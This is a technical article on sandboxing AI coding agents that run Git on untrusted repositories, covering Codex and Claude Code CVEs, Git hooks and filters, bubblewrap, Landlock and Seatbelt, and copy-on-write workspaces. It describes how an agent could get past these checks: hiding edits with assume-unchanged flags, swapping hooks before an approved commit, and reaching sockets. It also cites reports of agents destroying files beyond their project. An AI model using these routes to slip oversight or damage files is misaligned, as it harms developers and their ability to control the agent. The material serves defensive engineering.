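In Codex, the flaw was in how the program itself collected Git metadata. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19592* (2026) explains that Codex didn't disable core.fsmonitor, so a program named by the repository could run outside the command sandbox and without approval. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19590* (2026) describes the same problem with core.hooksPath, which tells Git where to find hooks. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19593* (2026) reports that Codex Desktop could start a filter, a program that converts file contents for Git, as soon as the user opened a folder.

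VulnCheck's *Hermes Agent 0.18.2* gives a fix for Hermes too, though it identifies a commit instead of a release:

| Product | What could start a program | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot CLI | core.fsmonitor and similar settings in an embedded bare repository | 1.0.43 |
| Codex CLI | core.fsmonitor | 0.131.0 |
| Codex Desktop | core.fsmonitor, or a filter | 26.519.22136 on macOS, 26.519.21041 on Windows |
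| Hermes Agent | core.fsmonitor | Commit f6234d0 (versions 0.18.2 to 0.21.0 are affected) |

OpenCVE shows a severity of 9.8 for the filter flaw in Codex Desktop and 7.3 for the monitor flaw. The gap is misleading because the 9.8 is calculated for an attack that needs no action by the user, but according to the description, the user must open the prepared repository.

A repository's own core.fsmonitor setting overrides the user's global one, so blanking the global setting, as OpenCVE's automatically generated advice on CVE-2026-19592 suggests, isn't enough. The adapter has to pass its settings on the command line or through the environment variables that Copilot CLI uses. Both override all configuration files.

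Git commands that contact a server can start more programs. OSV's *CVE-2026-49959*, on a web interface for Hermes, lists credential helpers, password prompts, proxies and a remote address format that runs a command. It also lists inherited environment variables, such as the one that names the SSH program, as a risk. An adapter can avoid all of these by not fetching during an identity check.

### Read-only commands that write files

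Git diff and git show normally print their results, but both accept an option that writes the output to a file. An adapter that allows these commands with any options therefore lets the agent write files. If the output replaces the repository's configuration, a later Git command may start a program. Another option lets git diff compare files outside the repository, so the agent can read them.

A list of forbidden options must also cover abbreviations, because Git accepts any unambiguous prefix of a long option. Commey's broker refuses 14 options that write files, start programs or select another repository, and all their abbreviations. It also requires the subcommand to come first, since options before the subcommand can change the configuration or the directory.

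The broker allows a short list of subcommands, including status, diff, log, show, rev-parse and add. Subcommands that change history or the working tree, such as commit and merge, need approval. An allowlist is safer than a list of forbidden subcommands because a new Git version may introduce one that the adapter's developer doesn't know about.

The adapter also has to check the arguments that Git will receive. If it approves a command string and then passes it to a shell, the shell may split or expand the string in ways the adapter didn't check. MITRE's *CVE-2026-19591* classifies a Codex flaw involving Git and PowerShell as a failure to neutralise escape, meta or control sequences. An adapter can avoid shell parsing by starting Git directly with a list of arguments.

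### A safe way to call Git

For its own checks, an adapter needs only a few fixed commands. This one lists the paths changed by a single commit in "orders":

```
environment, with everything else removed:
    PATH                      a fixed list of system directories
    HOME                      an empty directory
    GIT_CONFIG_NOSYSTEM       1
    GIT_CONFIG_GLOBAL         /dev/null
    GIT_CEILING_DIRECTORIES   /work
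    GIT_OPTIONAL_LOCKS        0

in a sandbox without writing, network or other programs:
    /usr/bin/git
        --git-dir=/work/orders/.git
        --work-tree=/work/orders
        --no-pager
        --no-replace-objects
        -c safe.bareRepository=explicit
        -c core.fsmonitor=false
        -c core.hooksPath=/dev/null
        diff-tree -r --name-only --no-commit-id --no-renames
                  --no-ext-diff --no-textconv <full commit hash>
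```

The first two options specify the Git directory and the working tree, so Git doesn't search for a repository. They also override a repository configuration setting that could make Git treat /work/billing as the working tree of "orders".

If the adapter gives Git the repository's locations and then queries Git for them, Git returns the same values, so the result can't serve as an identity check. The adapter must therefore find and validate the locations first, by reading the .git entry and the worktree pointers, and use Git only to query commits and files. Git also skips its ownership check when a command specifies the Git directory, so the adapter must check the owner itself.

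GIT_CEILING_DIRECTORIES stops Git's upward search for a repository before it reaches /work. Neither this variable nor safe.bareRepository affects the command above, because it doesn't search. Both affect any further Git process that starts without fixed locations, and the adapter should also set them in the agent's environment. The agent can remove them there, so they prevent accidents but don't confine a hostile agent.

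Ignoring the system and global configuration excludes the developer's pager, diff tools and aliases, but it can also exclude filters the project needs. Git LFS, an extension for large files, usually stores its filter settings in the global configuration, and without them git status may report unchanged large files as modified. If a project depends on such a filter, the adapter can define that one filter on the command line and allow its program to run in the sandbox.

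diff-tree is one of Git's commands for scripts, which ignore many of the display settings that affect git diff and git log. The last two options in the example disable external diff programs and text converters. Commey first tried to disable external diff programs by setting diff.external to an empty string, but Git then tried to run an empty command for every textual diff. His tests had missed the error because they only asked for a summary of changes.

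Older versions of Git ignore settings they don't recognise, so Git commands would succeed without the protection those settings provide. Git added GIT_CONFIG_GLOBAL in version 2.32 and safe.bareRepository in 2.38. An adapter should check Git's version at startup and refuse to run if it is too old.

### Names that the repository chooses

An adapter can disable core.fsmonitor with a command-line setting because the option's name is always the same. The repository's configuration can define a filter under any name and set the program it runs, while an attributes file determines which files use it. A fixed list of command-line settings therefore can't cover every possible filter.

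The sandbox is a better defense against filters than having the adapter read the configuration first and override each filter it finds. The configuration can include other files, and a program left running in the workspace could add a filter between the check and the Git command. Git needs a system call to start a filter program, whatever the filter is named, and the kernel can block that call.

An alternative is to allow only settings known to be harmless. Nieder proposed this on Git's mailing list in 2017, with an option to stop trusting any files in .git. According to Git's manual, Git still runs commands from an untrusted repository's configuration and hooks, so the adapter has to protect against this.

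Commey's broker fixes the repository and working-tree locations, ignores the system and global configuration, and passes 14 command-line settings that override the repository's own. These settings disable hooks, the file-system monitor, the pager, the editor, credential helpers and the SSH command. They also limit Git to local files, so it can't fetch or push over the network. The broker runs Git in a sandbox that permits only programs from Git's own toolchain.

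Commey then removed the Git guard, which includes the pinned settings and the option filter, and the command sandbox, first separately and then together. He counted how many of his 74 test attacks newly succeeded:

| Removed protection | Newly successful attacks | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Git guard | 1 | Wrote to the repository's configuration through an output option |
| Command sandbox | 2 | Ran a filter, and read a file outside the workspace through git diff |
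| Both | 5 | The three above, plus running a file-system monitor and emptying a file outside the workspace |

The sandbox couldn't stop the write to the configuration because Git has to write to its own directory to stage or commit changes. The guard couldn't stop the filter because it didn't have the filter's name. Either protection alone stopped the monitor and the write outside the workspace.

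These results make a good case for using both protections, since each stopped something the other missed. They don't show how much each of the 14 settings contributes, because Commey removed the whole guard at once. The counts also depend on which attacks he wrote, so a two-to-one count doesn't mean the sandbox is twice as useful as the guard.

The adapter only needs to read during an identity check, so the sandbox can be stricter than Commey's. Blocking all writes, including those to .git, would also stop the configuration attack.

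### When Git gives a false answer

A sandbox can stop a malicious program from damaging the developer's files but still let it falsify the check. If a file-system monitor reports that nothing has changed, git status may skip an edited file and report a clean working tree. A filter can turn an edited file back into its committed version before Git compares the two. The adapter should therefore disable the monitor even inside a sandbox, and treat a blocked filter as a failed check.

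Some data in .git can make Git's reports wrong without starting a program. The index can mark a file as "assume unchanged", which makes Git skip checking it for edits. Developers use this flag to speed up Git or, less wisely, to hide local changes. An agent that can write to the index can set the flag to hide an edit to a build script from the adapter's final comparison.

The adapter can avoid these flags by building a temporary index outside the workspace from the assigned commit and comparing the workspace files with that index. Git then has to read all the tracked files again, which takes longer in a large repository. For a few important files, the adapter can instead compare its own hashes, without using Git.

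Git's replacement references can also make one commit appear in place of another. They let a developer correct old history without changing every later commit, but they could make an unrelated commit appear to descend from the assigned one. The option `--no-replace-objects` makes Git read the original commits. The adapter needs this option both when it tests ancestry at the end of a task and when it lists changed paths.

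### Reading the files directly

An adapter can get the current branch and commit without running Git. It reads HEAD and, if that names a branch, looks up the branch's commit:

```
current_commit(git_dir, common_dir):
    text = contents of git_dir + "/HEAD"
    if text is a full commit hash:   return it
    if text is not "ref: refs/heads/" and a valid branch name:   refuse
    name = text without "ref: "
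    if common_dir has a file called name:   value = its contents
    else:   value = entry for name in common_dir + "/packed-refs"
    if value is a full commit hash:   return value
    else:   refuse
```

For "orders", HEAD points to the branch refs/heads/invoice-rounding, and the file at that path in the common directory contains the hash. The adapter should open these files with the same protection against links as any other file in the workspace.

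The adapter only reads text here, so no setting can make it start a program. But Git's storage formats can change. The newer reftable format keeps branches in binary files and leaves a placeholder in HEAD, so the function above would fail. In that case, the function should return an error, and the adapter can then run Git inside the sandbox.

Reading HEAD doesn't show which files changed or whether one commit descends from another. For that, the adapter would have to read Git's compressed objects, and a library would be better than new code. The developer should check whether the library runs filters or other configured programs.

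King (2020) suggests cloning the untrusted repository and running Git in the clone, which has a fresh configuration. This works well for checking ancestry and changed paths, but the clone leaves out uncommitted changes, including staged ones. Making the clone still runs Git on the original repository, so the adapter should clone inside the sandbox, with write access only to a temporary directory.

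For the rounding error, the adapter could read HEAD directly at the start and before each commit. That way, it would need to run Git in the sandbox only at the end, to check the ancestry and list the changed paths.

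## What does a read-only sandbox enforce?

In a read-only sandbox, the kernel lets a process and its child processes read files but refuses every attempt to change one. If a test script in "orders" tries to overwrite the rate table in /work/billing, the call that opens the table for writing fails. It fails whether the script uses an absolute path, "..", a symbolic link or a path it built while running, because the kernel applies the rule to whatever the path leads to. Another program can't exploit a gap between the check and the use, because the kernel does both in one system call.

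Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* notes that the sandbox's limits, unlike permission rules, still hold if an approved command does more than its name suggests.

The kernel generally checks access when a process opens a file. If the adapter has a file open for writing and the sandboxed command inherits the descriptor, the command can still write to that file. Before starting the command, the adapter should close every descriptor the command doesn't need.

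### Bubblewrap and Landlock on Linux

On Linux, every process belongs to a mount namespace, which determines the file systems it sees and their paths. Bubblewrap creates a new namespace, attaches the existing file system as read-only, and starts the command there. For a review of "orders", an adapter might run:

```
bwrap
    --ro-bind / /                 the whole file system, read-only
    --dev /dev                    a minimal set of devices
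    --proc /proc                  information on the sandbox's own processes
    --unshare-user --unshare-pid --unshare-net
    --chdir /work/orders
    <command>
```

The first option also covers any other disk mounted below the root directory. If the command follows "shared" into the billing project, the path it reaches is also read-only. A hard link doesn't make a file writable either, because the kernel checks the mount through which the process reached the file. The unshare options give the command its own process list, a network with no outside connection, and a separate user namespace, which lets an ordinary user set up the sandbox. Before starting the command, bubblewrap drops the privileges needed to make a mount writable again. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) found that Codex uses the same kinds of isolation on Linux.

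Landlock, a feature of the Linux kernel, lets a process restrict itself without changing its view of the file system. The process lists the kinds of access to restrict, such as writing to a file or creating a directory. It can add rules that permit some of these below particular directories. Once the restrictions are active, the kernel denies any listed access that no rule permits. Child processes inherit the restrictions, and no process can lift them. For a read-only sandbox, the process lists every kind of write access and adds no rules that permit any of them.

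A read-only sandbox may not block every kind of change. Before Linux 6.2, Landlock couldn't stop a process from truncating a file, so a command could empty a file it couldn't otherwise edit. Landlock also doesn't control changes to a file's permissions or owner. Its rules only grant access, so a program can't permit a whole directory and then exclude one of its subdirectories.

Willison (2025) reports in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* that, in November 2025, Codex used Landlock to restrict file access and seccomp, a system-call filter, to restrict network access. Codex now uses bubblewrap with seccomp by default and keeps Landlock as a fallback. OpenAI warns in notes on a compatibility fix that switching back to Landlock weakens the default sandbox and breaks some policies that set different rules for different paths.

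### Seatbelt on macOS

Seatbelt is the sandbox built into macOS. An adapter starts a command through the program sandbox-exec and supplies a profile, a text that lists what the command may do. The core of a read-only profile is short:

```
(version 1)
(deny default)
(allow process-exec)
(allow process-fork)
(allow file-read*)
```

A usable profile needs more entries, because the second line also blocks the network and most system services.

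Seatbelt checks a file's resolved path against the sandbox profile, so Anthropic tells Mac users to allow writes to /private/tmp rather than /tmp, which is a symbolic link to it. A hard link in a writable directory can bypass this check, but a profile that allows no writes avoids the problem.

### Restricted tokens on Windows

Wiesen writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Windows had no ready-made sandbox suited to a coding agent. AppContainer, the native Windows sandbox, is for programs whose file needs are known in advance. Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine that is separate from the developer's files and unavailable on Windows Home. Integrity levels, which rank processes by trust, would have opened the workspace to every low-ranked process on the machine.

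OpenAI instead combined access lists with write-restricted tokens. An access list records which identities may use a file or directory, and a token holds the identities a process can present. With a write-restricted token, Windows allows a write only if both the user and at least one identity on a separate restricted list have permission. Codex adds an invented identity to that list and gives it write access only to chosen directories. If no directories are chosen, the command can read but generally not write.

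The restricted list also contains Everyone, an identity that covers all users. The sandbox can therefore still write to a directory that Everyone may write to, unless the directory's access list explicitly excludes the sandbox.

The first version of OpenAI's Windows sandbox blocked network access only through environment variables, which a program could ignore. The current version runs commands under a separate Windows account, because a firewall rule can target an account but not a restricted token. Setting up the account requires administrator rights. OpenAI still offers the weaker version as a fallback.

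The separate account can't read most of the developer's files by default, so the setup grants it read access to common directories. A change recorded on git.halfakop.ru excludes the .ssh directory because OpenSSH reports a problem if another account can read the keys inside. This also protects the keys from the agent's commands.

### Codex's read-only mode

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two ways to run Codex in read-only mode:

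| Operation | Approval on request | Approval set to "never" |
|---|---|---|
| Read files | Permitted | Permitted |
| Edit files | Needs approval | Refused |
| Run commands | Needs approval | Refused, beyond what reading files requires |
| Use the network | Needs approval | Refused |

OpenAI's *Sandbox* states that read-only mode requires approval to run commands, but the newer documentation on permission profiles describes the built-in `:read-only` profile as keeping local command execution read-only. That wording implies that some commands run inside the sandbox, so an adapter shouldn't count on an approval prompt before every command.

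Approvals weaken the guarantee, because an approved escalation isn't subject to the permission profile. If the user approves a formatter that needs to write, it can change files even in a session that started as read-only. The user can also let a second model review these requests, so a write may go ahead without a person seeing it. OpenAI notes that this model has no requests to review when approval is set to "never", so an adapter meant to provide read-only review should use that setting.

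Commands have no network access by default. A custom profile can combine read-only file access with network access to a list of domains. Web search is separate, and by default it uses an index that OpenAI maintains, even if commands are offline. The user can turn web search off.

Conflicting settings can also undo the read-only mode. OpenAI's Codex has two configuration systems, the older sandbox modes and the newer permission profiles, which are still in beta. If any loaded configuration file sets a sandbox mode, Codex normally ignores the default permission profile. So if an adapter selects `:read-only` as the default profile but the developer's own configuration sets the older `workspace-write` mode, the agent can edit "orders". An adapter should check which settings are in force, or pass the older read-only option on the command line.

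### Claude Code's optional sandbox

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes Claude Code as read-only by default, meaning it needs permission before changing files or running most commands. Claude Code itself applies this rule. The kernel enforces limits only when the user enables the sandbox, which uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux.

The built-in sandbox covers commands run through the Bash, PowerShell and Monitor tools, and any processes those commands start. The built-in file tools, hooks and Model Context Protocol servers run directly on the host. By default, sandboxed commands can write to the working directory. Turning on the sandbox and asking for a review of "orders" therefore doesn't make the session read-only.

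An adapter can add a rule that denies edits anywhere in the workspace. Claude Code applies such rules to its file tools and merges their paths into the sandbox configuration, so one rule should cover both. The rule doesn't cover hooks or tool servers, which may write files on their own. The adapter should also turn off the option that lets Claude Code retry a failed command outside the sandbox after approval.

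To cover the remaining parts, the adapter can start Claude Code inside Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a separate program that wraps a whole process. The documented setup includes write access to the project directory, but an adapter for reviews can leave that out. Claude Code still needs to write its own state and contact the model's provider, so the sandbox can't block all writes or all network access. Anthropic warns that a session with write access to Claude Code's configuration could add hooks that run without a sandbox in the next session, so the adapter has to protect the configuration files or discard them after each session.

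Codex avoids much of this by applying its sandbox to file operations and commands, while the main program stays outside the sandbox and contacts the model. However, its permission profiles don't cover tool servers or app connectors either. An adapter for either product should disable the tool servers that a review doesn't need.

### Eleven systems and four positions

Barbaste and colleagues examined the source code of eleven agent systems in July 2026. Three of them had an operating-system sandbox, counting Claude Code's optional one:

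| Position | Systems |
|---|---|
| Native sandbox on three operating systems | Codex CLI, Gemini CLI |
| Optional sandbox | Claude Code |
| Containers or other execution backends | OpenHands, mini-swe-agent, Hermes |
| No operating-system sandbox | Aider, Mistral Vibe, OpenCode, OpenClaw, Pi |

The entry for Gemini CLI doesn't show that its sandbox is on by default, and Rombaut found no isolation in the version he examined, so an adapter should check the setting. Claude Code's entry is based on source code from March 2026, but Anthropic's current documentation also describes the sandbox as optional.

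Neither company size nor program size explains the differences. Hermes and OpenCode are among the larger systems in the study, and neither has its own operating-system sandbox. Barbaste and colleagues found that such sandboxes take thousands of lines of code in the systems that have them.

OpenAI argues that a sandbox should be on by default so that users can rely on enforced limits instead of trusting the agent to stay within them. Wiesen writes that before Codex had a sandbox on Windows, users had to either approve nearly every command, even ones that only read files, or give Codex full access.

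Compatibility is the best reason to make a sandbox optional. Some tools don't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, which also requires extra packages on Linux and doesn't run natively on Windows. But an optional sandbox doesn't protect developers who never turn it on, and they are probably the ones who have thought least about the risk.

A container puts the agent and all its tools inside one boundary, and a virtual machine also has a separate kernel. If a container's configuration prevents Codex's own sandbox from working, OpenAI recommends relying on the container. Processes in the container can still access whatever the adapter mounts there, so for a read-only task the adapter has to mount the repository read-only and keep unneeded credentials out.

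OpenCode uses rules instead of a sandbox. It parses each shell command, resolves the paths in the arguments of file commands, and asks for approval if any of them are outside the project. This catches a command that copies a file from /work/billing, but not a test that opens the same file.

Pi's developers reject a built-in sandbox because a partial one "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". A Claude Code user, for example, could easily assume that the sandbox covers the edit tool. This risk is a reason to state the sandbox's coverage clearly, but it doesn't justify running an unfamiliar test suite with all of the developer's permissions.

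### What a read-only agent can still do

A read-only agent can still follow "shared" into the billing project. By default, Claude Code's sandbox also lets commands read the user's SSH keys and Amazon Web Services credentials. Commands can read credentials in environment variables without opening any file, so the adapter should remove them before it starts the agent.

Even inside "orders", an agent may be able to read too much, because the Git directory contains other branches and commits newer than the assigned revision. An agent asked to find the cause of an old bug could read the later commit that fixed it, or recover a password that someone committed and then deleted. The adapter can export the assigned commit's files to a separate directory and give the agent only that directory. If the task needs history, it can prepare a repository that contains only the assigned commit and its ancestors.

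Network access lets the agent send out whatever it reads. Anthropic argues that file and network restrictions depend on each other, because a compromised agent could send out SSH keys over an open network, or use unrestricted file access to escape the sandbox and get network access. A list of permitted domains helps only if those domains are trustworthy. The proxy in Claude Code's sandbox checks the requested domain name but doesn't inspect encrypted traffic.

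Turning off the network for commands doesn't stop data from reaching the model. Anthropic states that the files Claude reads go to its own service or to another configured provider, with or without a sandbox. If a secret must not reach that provider, the agent must not be able to read it.

Local services can also act on the agent's behalf, using their own permissions. Many accept requests through a Unix socket, which appears in the file system but connects to another running program. A read-only mount doesn't block these connections because connecting to a socket doesn't change a file. For example, the Docker service often runs with administrator rights and can change files that the agent can't. A separate network namespace doesn't block sockets that a process reaches through a file path.

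Codex's network proxy permits only listed sockets, and OpenAI advises users to list them sparingly. On Linux, Claude Code can block Unix sockets with an optional seccomp filter. Administrators who rely on the sandbox for reviews should install this filter, because the basic file restrictions leave the sockets open.

### Restricting what the agent can read

A custom Codex profile can limit commands to the repository and the files that common tools need to run. For a review of "orders", it might look like this:

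```
default_permissions = "review-orders"

[permissions.review-orders.filesystem]
":minimal" = "read"
glob_scan_max_depth = 3

[permissions.review-orders.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
"." = "read"
"**/*.env" = "deny"

[permissions.review-orders.network]
enabled = false
```

The `:minimal` entry stands for the system paths that common developer tools need. No entry covers /work/billing, so a command that follows "shared" can't read the rate table. The profile also leaves out the developer's SSH keys and any local service sockets outside the listed paths.

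This approach is safer than permitting the whole disk and denying known secrets, because the developer doesn't have to think of every secret. But secrets inside the repository still need their own rules. On Linux and Windows, Codex scans for files matching patterns such as `**/*.env` before the sandbox starts. The scan has a depth limit in this example, so a matching file deep in the tree may remain readable. A file the developer adds during the session may also remain readable. For important secrets, the adapter should list exact paths or keep the files out of the workspace.

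Anthropic's example for Claude Code denies reads in the home directory, except in the project. In the running example, this would leave /work/billing readable because /work is outside the home directory. The adapter also has to deny reads in /work, except in /work/orders. It should use rules that also apply to the built-in Read tool, since the setting for sandboxed commands doesn't cover that tool.

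Claude Code combines permitted read paths from several settings files, including the project's own. An organisation can make Claude Code accept only the paths in its managed settings, so that neither the developer nor the repository can add to them.

Limiting which files the agent can read can also hide files that a task needs. If the agent works in the linked worktree /work/orders-fix, Git needs the common directory, /work/orders/.git. Permitting that directory lets Git commands work again but exposes the repository's whole history. Compilers and language runtimes installed in the developer's home directory need similar exceptions. An adapter should permit only those directories, because opening the whole home directory would expose the credentials again.

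### Which tasks work without writing

A read-only sandbox suits tasks whose result is text:

| Task | Likely result | What may get in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Search or explain code | Works | Files outside the permitted view |
| Review a change | Works | Missing history |
| Audit source code for flaws | Works | Online vulnerability databases need the network |
| Check the repository's status | Works | Git can't save a refreshed index |
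| Run tests | Often fails | Temporary files, caches and reports |
| Build the project | Usually fails | Build output |
| Install dependencies | Fails | Downloads and new files |

All four agents from model providers in Barbaste and colleagues' study have a read-only planning mode, but these modes don't necessarily use a read-only sandbox. Gemini CLI's, for example, restricts the model to read-only tools until the user approves its plan. This works well if the tools really are read-only, but it doesn't replace kernel restrictions when a task involves running the project's code.

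Some tests run normally because their programs don't need a cache. Python, for instance, continues if it can't save compiled bytecode. A test that creates a temporary database will fail. If the sandbox has its own network, a test that connects to a database on the host will also fail.

The agent may mistake such a failure for a bug in "orders" and propose changing working code to make the error disappear. The error message also depends on the mechanism. A bubblewrap sandbox usually reports "Read-only file system", Landlock reports "Permission denied", and Seatbelt reports "Operation not permitted". The adapter should therefore tell the model which restrictions apply and mark tests that failed because of them as not run.

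The agent can still help fix the rounding error without writing to the workspace. It reads src/totals.py, finds the faulty calculation and returns a patch as text. The adapter then checks the patch's paths and either applies the patch through its own file tools or leaves that to the developer. This works well for small changes, but the agent can't run the tests against its patch until some part of the file system is writable.

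## How can writing be allowed without opening the rest?

The agent needs at least one writable directory to fix the rounding error and run the tests. The safest approach is to start from the read-only view and add /work/orders as a writable root, so that any path nobody thought about stays read-only. Such a path would stay writable if the adapter started from full access and blocked only the paths known to be dangerous.

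Codex builds its Linux sandbox in this order. According to OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox* (2026), it first mounts the whole file system read-only, then adds each writable root, then makes certain paths inside those roots read-only again. For "orders", a simplified version looks like this:

```
bwrap
    --ro-bind / /                                       everything read-only
    --bind /work/orders /work/orders                    the workspace writable
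    --ro-bind /work/orders/.git /work/orders/.git       Git's data read-only
    --ro-bind /work/orders/.codex /work/orders/.codex   the agent's settings too
    --tmpfs /tmp                                        a private temporary directory
    --dev /dev --proc /proc
    --unshare-user --unshare-pid --unshare-net
    --chdir /work/orders
    <command>
```

The adapter mounts the read-only .git after the writable workspace because a later mount covers an earlier one. In the reverse order, the workspace mount would cover .git and make it writable.

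By default, Codex treats the machine's own /tmp as part of the workspace, according to OpenAI. A private temporary directory is safer because other programs also keep files in /tmp, but it hides any files in the shared /tmp that a test needs.

A command that follows the "shared" symlink still can't write to the billing project, because the link's target lies outside the writable mount. But if /work/orders already contains a hard link to a file in /work/billing, the command can change that file through the writable mount. On Linux, a sandboxed command can't create such a link, because the kernel doesn't allow hard links between two mounts, even if both show the same disk. The adapter can therefore scan for files with several names just once, before the first command, as long as no later command runs outside the sandbox. Seatbelt doesn't use mounts, so the adapter can't rely on a single scan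 on macOS.

### The more specific path wins

Rules for nested directories can conflict. Codex lets the rule with the more specific path win, and OpenAI illustrates this with three rules, in which /repo is writable, /repo/a is closed and /repo/a/b is writable:

| Path | Most specific rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| /repo/src/main.py | /repo is writable | Commands can read and write it |
| /repo/a/notes.txt | /repo/a is closed | Commands can neither read nor write it |
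| /repo/a/b/out.txt | /repo/a/b is writable | Commands can read and write it |

Codex gets this result by applying the rules from the least to the most specific path, so each narrower rule overrides the broader one. If two rules name the same path, "deny" takes priority over "write", and "write" over "read".

A rule for a directory is stronger than a rule for one file in it, so the adapter should protect the whole directory. If only a settings file is read-only, a command may be able to rename its directory and create a new one under the old name.

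Landlock alone can't make .git read-only inside a writable workspace, because its rules only grant access. The adapter could grant write access to src and tests separately, but the agent then couldn't create files at the top of the repository. Permission to create them there would also apply inside .git. A second layer of Landlock restrictions has the same problem, because it can also only grant access to directory trees.

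An earlier version of Codex's sandbox therefore mounted the protected paths read-only before applying Landlock, according to OpenAI's *linux sandbox*. Codex now falls back on Landlock only for policies that its older, simpler permission model can express. It keeps all others on bubblewrap so that the nested exclusions still hold.

Seatbelt can state an exclusion directly:

```
(allow file-write*
    (require-all
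        (subpath "/work/orders")
        (require-not (subpath "/work/orders/.git"))
        (require-not (subpath "/work/orders/.codex"))))
```

OpenAI's *codex-core* (2026) lists the same protected paths for macOS.

### Why "git commit" fails

With these mounts, the agent can edit src/totals.py but can't commit the change. Staging a file writes to the index, and committing adds objects and moves the branch, all of which are stored in .git. Creating a branch or stashing changes fails for the same reason. OpenAI's developers introduced this protection on macOS in *feat: make .git read-only within a writable root*, accepting that "git commit" would fail by default and that Codex would have to ask for permission.

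Protecting .git is worth the inconvenience because it also contains hooks and configuration that can start programs. But asking the user to approve each commit is also risky, because an approved command can run outside the sandbox. The hooks in .git are still intact, but many projects set core.hooksPath to a directory of tracked files so that every developer gets the same hooks, and the agent can edit those files. If the agent has changed a hook and the user approves a commit, Git runs the changed version with all of the developer's permissions.

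An adapter can avoid this by making the commit itself with hooks disabled and running the project's checks separately inside the sandbox. *Safer local Git autonomy for sandboxed Codex without broad .git write access* describes a similar tool, codex-safe-git, which runs as a Model Context Protocol server. It can show the status and short summaries of changes, prepare a branch, and commit exactly the files that a request names, but it has no remote operations. A Codex user built it because manual Git work and repeated approvals create pressure to grant broader permissions. This is a good compromise if the tool has the precautions needed in any program that runs Git on a workspace the agent can edit.

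### Worktrees, nested repositories and missing paths

In the linked worktree /work/orders-fix, .git is a pointer file. Codex's first version of the protection covered .git only when it was a directory, and its developers listed pointer files as a gap to close. Codex now makes both the pointer file and the Git directory it points to read-only.

The pointer needs protection because an agent that could rewrite it could direct Git to a repository the agent had created, with its own configuration. The target may lie inside another writable root, so it needs protection too. Suppose the developer adds /work/orders/.git as a writable root so that commits from /work/orders-fix will work. Under the documented rules, the worktree's own Git directory stays read-only, so Git can't update the index and the commit still fails. But the agent can now write to the hooks and configuration that all the worktrees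 share, because they are in the common directory, /work/orders/.git. An adapter should protect the common directory as well.

Git has to be able to read all of these paths. A bug report on Cursor's forum, *Sandboxing blocks access to the .git file of a git worktree*, describes a sandbox that blocked reads of the pointer file, so every Git command in the worktree failed. Docker's *Use Git with sandboxes* warns of the same result if a user mounts only a linked worktree, because the pointer then leads to a directory that the sandbox doesn't contain.

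Codex's automatic protection covers only a .git at the top of a writable root. One of OpenAI's tests confirms that .git stays writable if the root is the repository's parent directory. With /work as the writable root, the agent could change the hooks of every project there. The developers reason that a user who adds a root that isn't a repository has already accepted a risk. That is fair if the user chose knowingly, but an adapter may have inherited the setting from a configuration file. A nested repository such as /work/orders/tools/rates is exposed in the same way. The binding record already lists nested repositories, so the adapter can add a read-only mount for each one's .git.

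A read-only mount also requires an existing path to attach to, so a .codex directory that doesn't exist yet needs separate protection. In March 2026, a change recorded in OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox* (2026) closed this "first-write hole". On Linux, Codex mounts the empty device /dev/null at the first missing part of a protected path, so no command can create anything there. It does the same for a protected path that contains a symbolic link.

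Codex later relaxed this for compatibility. According to the commit log on git.halfakop.ru, it no longer automatically blocks the creation of a missing .git or .agents, though it still does so for .codex. An agent can therefore create a repository in a directory that had none, and the next Git command outside the sandbox would read a configuration the agent wrote. The adapter should check for new .git entries before it or anyone else runs Git there.

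### Keeping the agent's edits away from the original

None of these rules protects the files the agent is allowed to edit. If /work/orders is writable, the agent can delete the developer's unfinished work there without breaking a rule.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) examines 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. Harm reached beyond the project in 42 percent of the incidents and demonstrated exploits. A writable root would have prevented many of the writes and deletions outside the project. Among cases where it was known whether the user recovered the files, 40 percent involved permanent loss, sometimes of uncommitted work. These losses show that confining an agent to the project isn't enough to protect the project. The figures don't measure how often agents cause such losses, because people are more likely to report a disaster than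 a small nuisance.

The adapter can instead let the agent work on something other than the original files, and bring the results back after a check.

*Steerability via constraints* (Winninger, 2026) describes a setup in which the agent runs in a virtual machine or container with read-only access to the developer's repository. The agent makes a disposable clone in its own directory, where it can commit, rebase and create branches. At the end of each day, the developer fetches the agent's branches under a separate prefix and decides which to merge. A fast-forward-only merge fails if the developer's branch has diverged from the agent's.

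The fetch transfers commits and the files in them, but not the clone's hooks, configuration or ignored files. The adapter can then compare the new commits with the task's scope before they reach a working tree. In Winninger's setup, though, Git on the host opens a repository that the agent wrote, so the fetch should run in a sandbox too.

Winninger presents this as a work in progress, and his experiment tested how well a small model finds backdoors in code, not whether the isolation works. Docker's clone mode is a finished product with much the same arrangement. It adds a remote for the sandbox to the developer's repository, and the developer can fetch from that remote only while the sandbox is running. Removing the sandbox deletes any commits that nobody has fetched or pushed, so an adapter should fetch before it cleans up, even after a failed task.

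A **copy-on-write workspace** shows the agent the developer's actual files, including uncommitted ones, but stores its changes separately. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux sandbox that can do this without administrator rights. A supervising process intercepts the command's file operations and redirects writes to a second directory. When the command reads a file, it gets the changed version if there is one and the original otherwise. When the command ends, the adapter can apply the changes, discard them, or keep them for inspection.

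If a formatter rewrites forty files in "orders", the adapter can list them, compare them with the task's scope, which covers only src and tests, and discard all the changes before any reach the original files. Sandlock doesn't capture network activity this way, so discarding the file changes won't undo a request the command has already sent.

Wang and Zheng found that Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to startup time. Redis handled 75,200 write requests per second in Sandlock and 75,500 without it, a difference within the normal variation between runs. However, they ran the Redis test with the default static rules, which the kernel enforces by itself. They didn't measure the copy-on-write workspace, where file operations go through the supervisor.

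In Sandlock's network test, sending each message through the supervisor added about 35 microseconds to a round trip. If opening a file added the same delay, a build that opens 100,000 files would take roughly 3.5 seconds longer. Copying large files could add much more. Sandlock can also use BranchFS, a file system that captures the changes without involving the supervisor in every operation.

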